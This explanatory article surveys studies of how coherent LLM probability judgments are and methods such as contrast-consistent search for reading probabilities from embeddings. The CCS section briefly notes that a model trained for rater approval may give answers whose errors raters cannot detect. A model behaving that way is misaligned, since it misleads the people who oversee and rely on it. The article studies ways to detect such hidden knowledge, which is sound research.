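# Recovering event probabilities from language-model embeddings under axiomatic constraints

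## What coherent probabilities are, and where a model might hold them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer almost any question, including how likely an event is. Suppose a model is asked for the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die and answers 0.3. In a separate conversation, it is asked for the probability of rolling any other number and answers 0.9. Exactly one of these two events must happen, so their probabilities must sum to 1, but the model's answers sum to 1.2. Even someone who knows nothing about dice can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong.

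These numbers are invented, but the fault is common. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities models state for related events often conflict. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked whether more coherent probabilities could be recovered from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes internally before it answers. They gave their method no correct answers to learn from and required only that its output obey a rule of probability theory.

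### The axioms and what follows from them

The standard rules of probability date from a German monograph of 1933 by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. In its English edition, Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, starts from a set E of elementary events, meaning all the ways a trial can come out. For one roll of a die, E = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a subset of E, so "an odd number" is {1, 3, 5}. Two of his five axioms ensure that events combine into further events, such as "A or B" and "not A". The other three concern the numbers:

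- Every event has a probability, and it is never negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- The event that something in E happens has probability 1: P(E) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last of these is additivity. Applied repeatedly, it covers any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

The die answers broke the complement rule, P(A) + P(¬A) = 1, where ¬A is the event that A does not happen. The rule holds because A and ¬A exclude each other and together make up E, so additivity gives P(A) + P(¬A) = P(E), and P(E) is 1. Since P(¬A) cannot be negative, no probability exceeds 1.

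Monotonicity, the rule that P(B) ≥ P(A) whenever A implies B, follows from additivity and non-negativity. If A implies B, as rolling a 5 implies rolling an odd number, then B consists of A plus whatever part of B lies outside A. Additivity gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and ¬A), and the last term is at least 0, so P(B) ≥ P(A). A model that gave 0.3 to "a 5" and 0.25 to "an odd number" would break this rule even if its probabilities for each event and its complement summed to 1.

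Kolmogorov observes that any set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each elementary event, satisfies the axioms. For a die, they allow one-sixth for every face, but also 0.5 for the 5 and 0.1 for each other face, an assignment suitable for a loaded die. Choosing between the two requires facts about the die.

Philosophers apply the same axioms to credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Credences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent, a term that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Whether a language model has credences is contested, but we can still check whether any set of numbers is coherent.

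For a single event and its complement, Zhu and colleagues measure the failure with an incoherence score:

incoherence = |P(A) + P(¬A) − 1|

The die answers score |0.3 + 0.9 − 1| = 0.2. A pair that scores 0 obeys the complement rule, but the model's probabilities can still be incoherent. For example, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would score 0 on every pair, but its probabilities for the six faces of a die would sum to 3.

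It is often useful to express probabilities as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not. For rolling a 5 on a fair die, p is 1/6 and the log-odds are ln(1/5) = −1.609. For rolling anything else, p is 5/6 and the log-odds are ln(5) = +1.609. The two values differ only in sign because replacing an event with its complement swaps p and 1 − p, which inverts the fraction and so changes the sign of its logarithm. The complement rule therefore requires the two log-odds to sum to zero. The extraction method of Zhu and colleagues relies on this sign change. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The formula p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) converts log-odds x back into a probability.

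*Latent Coherence* (2026) compared the probability a model gave an event with the probability implied by its answers about the cases that could lead to that event. The average gap was 0.08 log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent of the seven models tested. Near even odds, those gaps are about two and three percentage points.

### Coherence, accuracy and two arguments

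Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Zhu and colleagues, who define accuracy as closeness to the true probabilities, give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 0.1 probability of heads and 0.9 of tails. The incoherence score is 0, but both probabilities are far from the true value of 0.5. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, because the true probabilities are. But incoherent probabilities can be more accurate than coherent ones. For example, 0.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails are incoherent, yet much closer to the truth than 0.1 and 0.9.

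One classic argument for wanting coherence for its own sake is that incoherent credences can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and to de Finetti, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out in detail. Assume that someone with credence q in a proposition regards q dollars as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. With the credences 0.3 and 0.9 from the die example, that person will pay 30 cents for a ticket on the 5 and 90 cents for a ticket on everything else. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents however the die lands.

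A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. If the two credences sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. Either way, the guaranteed loss per dollar of stake equals the incoherence score. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss, given suitable limits on which bets count. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that advises an investor and assigns a probability of 0.6 to both a price rise and a price fall.

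The argument is weaker than it looks as a warning about losing money, because the loss occurs only if somebody offers the bets and the holder of the credences accepts them. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that reversing the bets at the same prices guarantees a gain, so a parallel "Czech book" argument would recommend incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti themselves took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the fault is that the person values the same thing at two prices, and the bets only reveal it. The pair of tickets is worth exactly $1, but the credences imply a price of $1.20.

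The other answer appeals only to accuracy, not to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) develops it with the Brier score. The score adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If the die shows a 5, the credences 0.3 and 0.9 incur a penalty of (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.30. Otherwise, they incur 0.3² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.10. These penalties can be compared with those of two coherent replacements, one that subtracts 0.1 from each credence and one that divides each credence by their sum.

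| Credence in "5" | Credence in "not 5" | Penalty if a 5 comes up | Penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.280 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The pair 0.2 and 0.8 is more accurate than the original whatever happens, which is called accuracy dominance. For the Brier score and a wide family of similar scores, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible state of the world, and no coherent set has such an alternative. So a person can know that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate without knowing how the die will fall.

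The theorem guarantees that some coherent set is better than the original answers, but not that every coherent set is. Dividing by the sum gives 0.25 and 0.75, which obey the complement rule but are worse than the original answers whenever the die shows something other than a 5. The dominating pair also differs from the correct probabilities for a fair die, 0.167 and 0.833. Someone who repairs a model's incoherence therefore has reason to hope for better accuracy but must still check for it. Dice are useful for testing this because anyone can calculate the true probabilities.

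### Tokens, layers and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how a model gets from a question to a reply. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents a point in a high-dimensional space. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens, so the vector for "5" can reflect that the 5 is a face of a die and that the words "other than" come before it.

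In models that write text from left to right, the vector at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the vector at the prompt's last token can draw on the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts that vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so a reply such as "0.3" may take several runs.

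Here, "embedding" means the vector a model computes at the last token of a prompt, at a stated layer. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with the final layer, immediately before the logits, and repeated the analysis at earlier layers. For each die question, they ran the model twice, to get one embedding for the event and another for its complement.

### Three meanings of "the model's probability"

"The probability a model gives to an event" can mean any of three quantities, which can differ for the same model and the same question.

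With access to the logits, the easiest candidate to read is the probability of an answer token. For example, a model can be asked whether the next roll of a die will be a 5, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" can be taken as its probability of that event. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that this number should not generally be taken as the probability of the event. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a system that tries to predict the toss correctly should always say "heads", which puts the token's probability at 1. A system that imitates written text will reproduce how often people write "heads", which may have little to do with the coin. By the same reasoning, a model trying to answer the die question correctly should say "No" with near certainty, though the chance of a 5 is one in six.

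Another difficulty, raised by Keeling and Street, is that these probabilities belong to tokens, while credences concern propositions. A model can affirm a proposition with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and it also gives some probability to "probably" and to irrelevant words. Adding up the probabilities of the affirmative tokens solves part of this problem, but nobody has a principled way to count a 12% chance of "probably". The result also changes with the phrasing of the question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 within one run, but the probabilities of "Yes" to a question and "Yes" to its complement come from two separate runs, so they need not sum to 1.

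The second quantity is the judged probability, the number the model writes when asked for one. Wagner and Abend favour it in principle, because the correct reply to a request for a probability is the probability itself, but they do not claim that current models report such numbers well. Keeling and Street note that the written number is also a random draw, since the model might have produced 0.2 or 0.35 on another run. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly classes it as "a separate observable channel" from token probabilities. Researchers disagree about which of the two better indicates whether an answer is right, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even for identical answers.

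The third is a quantity encoded in the embeddings. An embedding contains far more information than the model's next word reveals, and some combination of its numbers might track how likely the event is. Researchers usually look for such a combination by training a probe, a small separate model that learns to compute the quantity from the embedding. Keeling and Street discuss probes that tell true statements from false ones better than chance. They count this as some evidence that models carry information about truth, but point out that it doesn't show that models attach a degree of confidence to each proposition.

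Zhu and colleagues thought such an encoded probability might be coherent even when the judged probability is not, because models generally describe complementary events correctly in words even where the probabilities they state are inconsistent. They compare this to people who do not always articulate what they think. However, any number extracted from an embedding depends on the extraction procedure as well as on the embedding. For example, one could define the log-odds of a 5 as the length of the question about the 5 minus the length of the question about the other faces, and define the log-odds of the complement with the questions swapped. The two log-odds always sum to zero, so the probabilities are coherent even though they contain no information about dice.

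## How far the probabilities that models state break the rules

The case for recovering coherent probabilities from a model's embeddings depends on how incoherent its stated probabilities are, and why. If a model's answers scatter at random around a coherent value, averaging repeated answers would recover that value without access to embeddings. Averaging would not remove systematic errors.

### Sums that should equal zero

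Zhu and Griffiths tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Twelve described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve described political and economic developments by 2025, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, the models gave a probability for each event, for both, for either, and for each event without the other.

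Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of them are:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and ¬A) − P(A or B)

The first is zero because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice. The second is zero because "A or B" is A plus the part of B outside A.

When people answer such questions, the average error depends on how many terms a sum adds and how many it subtracts. Sums with equal numbers of each, like the first one above, come out near zero. Sums with one extra positive term, like the second, come out above zero, and sums with two extra positive terms deviate about twice as much. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but no model's probabilities were coherent.

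The models' answers differed between events, so they were not producing this pattern by answering 0.5 to every question, which would give errors of exactly 0, 0.5 and 1. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a prompt five times, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for events near 0 or 1. People's repeated judgments vary in the same way.

### Two accounts of a coherent probability under noisy answers

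Psychologists had already proposed two explanations for the human pattern. Both assume that a person has a coherent probability, θ, in mind and that some process distorts it before the person states it.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assumed that people estimate an event's probability by recalling past cases and counting how many contain the event. People misread each case with a small probability d, counting an occurrence as a non-occurrence or the reverse. If a share θ of the cases contain the event, the mean estimate is (1 − d)θ + d(1 − θ), where the first term comes from occurrences read correctly and the second from non-occurrences misread. This simplifies to (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is closer to 0.5 than θ is. The model is called "probability theory plus noise".

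The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, put forward as an alternative, involves no misreading. A person recalls or imagines a small number of cases, N, in which the event either happens or does not. Taking the raw proportion would give extreme answers, since a single case can only yield 0 or 1. A sensible reasoner therefore combines the sample with a prior, an initial assumption about which probabilities are likely. The model uses a symmetric prior with one parameter, β, which works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it did not. If the event happens in S of the N cases, the judgment is (S + β)/(N + 2β). Since S averages Nθ, the mean judgment is:

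Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 4 and β = 1, the average estimate is two-thirds of θ plus one-sixth. It is 0.167 for an event that is impossible under the person's underlying model, 0.833 for a certain event, and 0.5 for an event with an even chance.

The effect on the second sum can be worked out for a fair die. Let A be "an odd number" and B be "a 5 or a 6", so "B and ¬A" is "a 6".

| Event | θ | Mean judgment |
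|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 3 or 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B and ¬A: 6 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| A or B: 1, 3, 5 or 6 | 0.667 | 0.611 |

The underlying probabilities satisfy the rule, since 0.500 + 0.167 − 0.667 = 0, but the mean judgments give 0.500 + 0.278 − 0.611 = 0.167. The three θ terms cancel because they are coherent, but each judgment also includes the constant β/(N + 2β). Adding two of these constants and subtracting one leaves β/(N + 2β), which is one-sixth here. A sum with two more positive terms than negative ones keeps two constants, and a sum with equal numbers of each keeps none. People and the four models showed this pattern.

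An event and its complement behave differently. Their mean judgments add up to:

[Nθ + N(1 − θ) + 2β]/(N + 2β) = (N + 2β)/(N + 2β) = 1

Two constants remain, but the θ terms here sum to 1 instead of 0, and the shrinkage reduces that sum by exactly the amount the constants add. For a die roll, the mean judgments are 0.278 for getting a 5 and 0.722 for not getting a 5, which sum to 1. The noise account gives the same result, because (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. Both accounts therefore imply that a person obeys the complement rule on average, even though they misreport nearly every probability.

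Only random scatter then breaks the rule, but it can still be considerable in a single pair of answers. With N = 4 and β = 1, the incoherence score for "a 5" and "not a 5" averages about 0.13, even though the two probabilities sum to 1 on average.

The two accounts predict identical means for all these sums whenever d = β/(N + 2β), and the models' answers could not distinguish between them. Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian Sampler because de Finetti's theorem lets next-word prediction be rewritten as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which they took to be the event's probability. The theorem requires that the order of the data not matter, which they conceded may not strictly hold for tokens. They also assumed that a model truthfully reports the hidden probability. Their explanation therefore assumes a coherent θ, which the data do not establish.

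Incoherence can also arise when no single θ underlies the answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, and each favours a different recognisable style. The first author wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in the other. A perfect next-word predictor will then affirm the claim with probability 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. Someone who buys a $1 ticket on the claim at 40 cents and sells one at 60 cents gains 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More training text would not remove the discrepancy, because the predictor is already perfect.

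Dragonevskiy accepts that a predictor of text can use style as evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of phrasing is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

### The complement rule in 2026

In one study, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave probabilities for two opposing outcomes that added up to almost exactly 1. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, repeated a study in which Americans had estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states before the 2020 election. In each of 553 sessions, they gave GPT-5 the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant and asked it 78 questions. The sum of the probabilities that Biden and Trump would win a given state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

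That result probably understates how far GPT-5 breaks the rules. Each session kept the last seven questions and answers in view, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 estimated Trump's chance in Ohio, any answer it had already given about Biden's chance there was still in view, so it could subtract that answer from 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the visible history to have only a minor influence, but they did not vary it.

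*Latent Coherence*, by Peter Potash, avoids the problem by putting every question to the model in a separate call. Some questions concern a hidden fact with two possible states, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, and others concern a fact with three. In each case, the probabilities of the states must sum to 1. The paper reports that the median gap between the sum and 1 is 0.02 or less for each of seven models from 2026. The median doesn't rule out occasional large failures, but current reasoning models typically come close to satisfying the rule even when they can't see their other answers.

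Smaller models answering without reasoning do much worse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model run with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the three labels are that a premise entails a second sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. For every label, they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not.

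Over 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The average difference was 0.293 using the probability of "yes" as the next token, and 0.122 using the probability the model stated when asked for one. By the token measure, Qwen leaned towards "no" on both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Its stated probabilities more often leaned towards "yes" on both (47 pairs) than "no" on both (10 pairs). Because the two measures gave opposite errors for the same model, Li and colleagues concluded that part of the incoherence comes from how the probability is read out.

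The complement-rule errors in these data are mostly systematic, contrary to the claim that they are only random scatter. If they were random, sums above and below 1 would balance. Instead, Jev's sums were too high by 0.054 on average, which accounts for most of its 0.064 gap, and the sums of Qwen's token probabilities were too low by 0.264. Li and colleagues repeated the questions and estimated that random variation alone would produce gaps of only 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities.

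### Additivity and monotonicity

The same items test additivity over three outcomes. The probabilities of the three labels should sum to 1, but Jev's summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71.

Costello and Watts's formula predicts that the probabilities of three mutually exclusive and exhaustive events will add up to 1 + d, so Jev's excess corresponds to d = 0.14. With that value, the formula predicts that the probabilities of the labels' complements will average 0.62, whereas coherent probabilities would average 0.67. Jev averaged 0.62 when the question described the complement as "either" of the other two labels, but 0.67 when it used the word "not". Shrinkage towards 0.5 therefore describes Jev's averages quite well except in questions that use "not".

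The mechanism behind the Bayesian Sampler fits less well. To shrink answers this much with β = 1, Jev would need to base each answer on about five samples. Two answers about an event with a one-in-three chance would then typically differ by about 0.16, but Jev's repeated answers differed by 0.012 on average. Neither account can explain Qwen's total of 0.71, because pulling each of three probabilities towards 0.5 can only raise their sum above 1.

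Monotonicity failures were less common. If the label is X, it is not Y, so "the label is not Y" must be at least as probable as "the label is X". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's token probabilities did so in 14.5%.

GPT-5 made errors on combined events even though its sums were nearly perfect. It gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of the two events alone in 18.8% of cases, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. It gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of the events alone in 18.7% of cases. People made these errors in 58.5% and 57.5% of cases. Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, whose result GPT-5 could not know. Its error rates fell to 12.9% and 14.7%, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain its advantage over people.

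*OptimismBench* (2026) found conjunction errors in 0% to 10% of cases across five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic. When the evidence for an outcome became stronger or weaker in steps, the same models moved the probability in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of checks. These moves don't by themselves break the axioms, because what a piece of evidence implies depends on how one reads it. But they do mean that a low rate of conjunction errors is not a good measure of how well a model uses evidence.

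### Probabilities that pass through a hidden fact

The main test in *Latent Coherence* uses a rule that connects more answers, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z)

Here, z runs over the possible states of a hidden fact. In one of Potash's items, the question is whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether a newspaper that has reported on the plant is careful. On the evidence supplied, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant closes is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

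Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities in separate calls. The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer for P(X) minus the log-odds of the value computed from its other answers. If a model answered 0.35 directly but its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.2.

A residual can come from inconsistent judgments by the model or from its sensitivity to wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". A residual that changes sign between wordings and averages zero comes from sensitivity to wording, while one that stays near the same non-zero value comes from inconsistent judgments. Potash estimates the noise from the spread among wordings, and the persistent part from the averages over the three wordings, after subtracting the noise that remains in those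 averages.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

All figures are in log-odds. The mean residual averages absolute values, while the persistent part is a root mean square over a subset of the questions. The root mean square gives large errors more weight, so it can exceed the mean residual, as it does for DeepSeek. The persistent part is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. These estimates use only 83 cases, so the estimate of zero for Opus is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14.

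On the probability scale, the average discrepancy was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Opus. Every model was nearly coherent on items that stated all the numbers and required only a calculation. The large residuals came from items that described the evidence in words and linked several claims, where Haiku's residual averaged 0.80 and even GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 0.16. Longer reasoning did not help, and the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer while DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

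Most of the persistent error varied from question to question. The part common to all questions had no consistent direction across models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the figures its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. A fixed correction could have removed some of the error if the models had shared a bias like the one Zhu and Griffiths found in older models, but Potash's results suggest it would remove little here.

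Because the items have exact answers, Potash could also compare coherence with accuracy. Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two conflicting estimates of the same probability cannot both be right. Replacing a model's direct answer with one computed from its other answers would make the set coherent, but the computed answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases.

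### Betting against all the answers at once

These tests check one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a whole set of answers. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. Three cut-offs, at zero and at one standard deviation either side, divide the possible returns into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session.

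In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between minus one and zero, 0.3833 to a return between zero and one, and 0.8167 to a return between minus one and one. The probabilities of the two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the whole. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole gains a third of that difference, 0.0111, whatever the stock does.

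The profit is per unit of total stake, with the stake divided among all the bets, so for an event and its complement it equals half the incoherence score. A guaranteed profit of 0.01 also means that the answers could be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.01, and that no smaller limit would be enough.

By this measure, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199. GPT-OSS-120B's 14 answers would need only small adjustments to become coherent, while at least one of Mistral's would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

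Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when they added events that linked two stocks or several days, or irrelevant remarks such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The most disruptive remarks raised the profit about tenfold. Averaging five answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical on every pass. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the incoherence, and asking about all 14 events together almost eliminated it. This supports the suspicion that GPT-5's visible earlier answers helped it obey the complement rule.

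Dragonevskiy ran a similar test on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the probability they gave to an affirmative answer. These probabilities were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same. Changing the format or negating the statement let a bettor make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15, which for an event and its complement would mean an incoherence score of 0.3. Dragonevskiy then trained models to withstand such bets. This cut the profit available from negation about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed that in the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent, but it was also nearly certain on most questions. Part of its coherence therefore reflected overconfidence, because giving a statement a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0 satisfies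 the sum rule even when the statement is false.

The strongest models of late 2026 come close to satisfying the complement rule, with typical gaps of 0.02 or less. They break rules that link more answers by one or two percentage points on average, and Haiku and Gemini Flash break them by much more when the evidence is verbal. Small open-weight models still have wide complement gaps, such as 0.12 for Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities and 0.29 for its token probabilities. Researchers can read embeddings only from models whose weights they have, so these smaller models are the ones where searching for more coherent internal probabilities is both possible and potentially useful.

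## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth through negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the first attempt to find beliefs in a model's embeddings by imposing a rule of probability. They used questions with definite answers, such as whether cats are mammals, rather than questions about uncertain events. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to win the approval of human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues thought such a model might still represent internally which statements are true, and they wanted to recover this information without relying on human labels or the model's own answers.

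Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's embeddings that obeys the complement rule, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. The method is based on the expectation that few other features of a text behave this way, so a direction that does might well be the one that represents truth.

### How the method works

CCS first turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model produces an embedding for each text, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

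These embeddings differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would obey the complement rule without indicating which text is true. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" embedding from each "Yes" embedding, and do the same for the "No" embeddings. This normalization removes the constant difference between the two groups.

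The probe then computes a probability from each normalized embedding:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, θ·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts log-odds into a probability, so θ·x + b serves as the log-odds that the text is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

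[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is the square of the incoherence score. It is zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to every answer. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes such a probe. It is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities, so minimizing it pushes one of them toward 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.8 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10.

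| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The confidence loss makes sense for questions like the one about cats, but the last two rows show that it rewards overconfidence about chance events, which is a problem for anyone who wants credences. For the question whether a fair die will show a 5, the correct probabilities are 1/6 and 5/6, but probabilities of 0 and 1 would give a lower loss. For a fair coin, the correct probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 have the highest loss of any coherent pair.

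To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]. For the pair 0.8 and 0.3, this gives 0.75. But the loss does not determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the one that was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also described a way to choose without labels. If CCS puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true must also be false, and the side CCS puts it on is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

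Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the answer depends only on the direction of θ. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), and since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. The length of θ affects how close the outputs come to 0 and 1, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also notes.

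CCS outputs can therefore be confident even when the answers are poor. On a set of reading questions, Fry and colleagues obtained confident outputs but only 52% accuracy with embeddings from one part of the question-answering model UnifiedQA. Embeddings from another part gave much less confident outputs but 98% accuracy. Fry and colleagues recommended that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

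### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after an adjustment that made the two answers equally common. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, which they treated as a ceiling.

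CCS also stayed accurate when each prompt was preceded by absurd questions and answers meant to mislead the models, including one that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, and most of the other models were robust to the absurd text. Both findings weaken the evidence of hidden knowledge, since the extra text may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

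The probes often transferred between datasets. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests that CCS learned more than the quirks of a single dataset.

But a simpler method that does not explicitly use the complement rule did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 70.1%. Burns and colleagues calculated the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for each pair, found the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component), and classified each pair by the sign of its difference along that direction. In experiments by Fry and colleagues on five datasets, even probes with random weights averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS. They concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss matters little.

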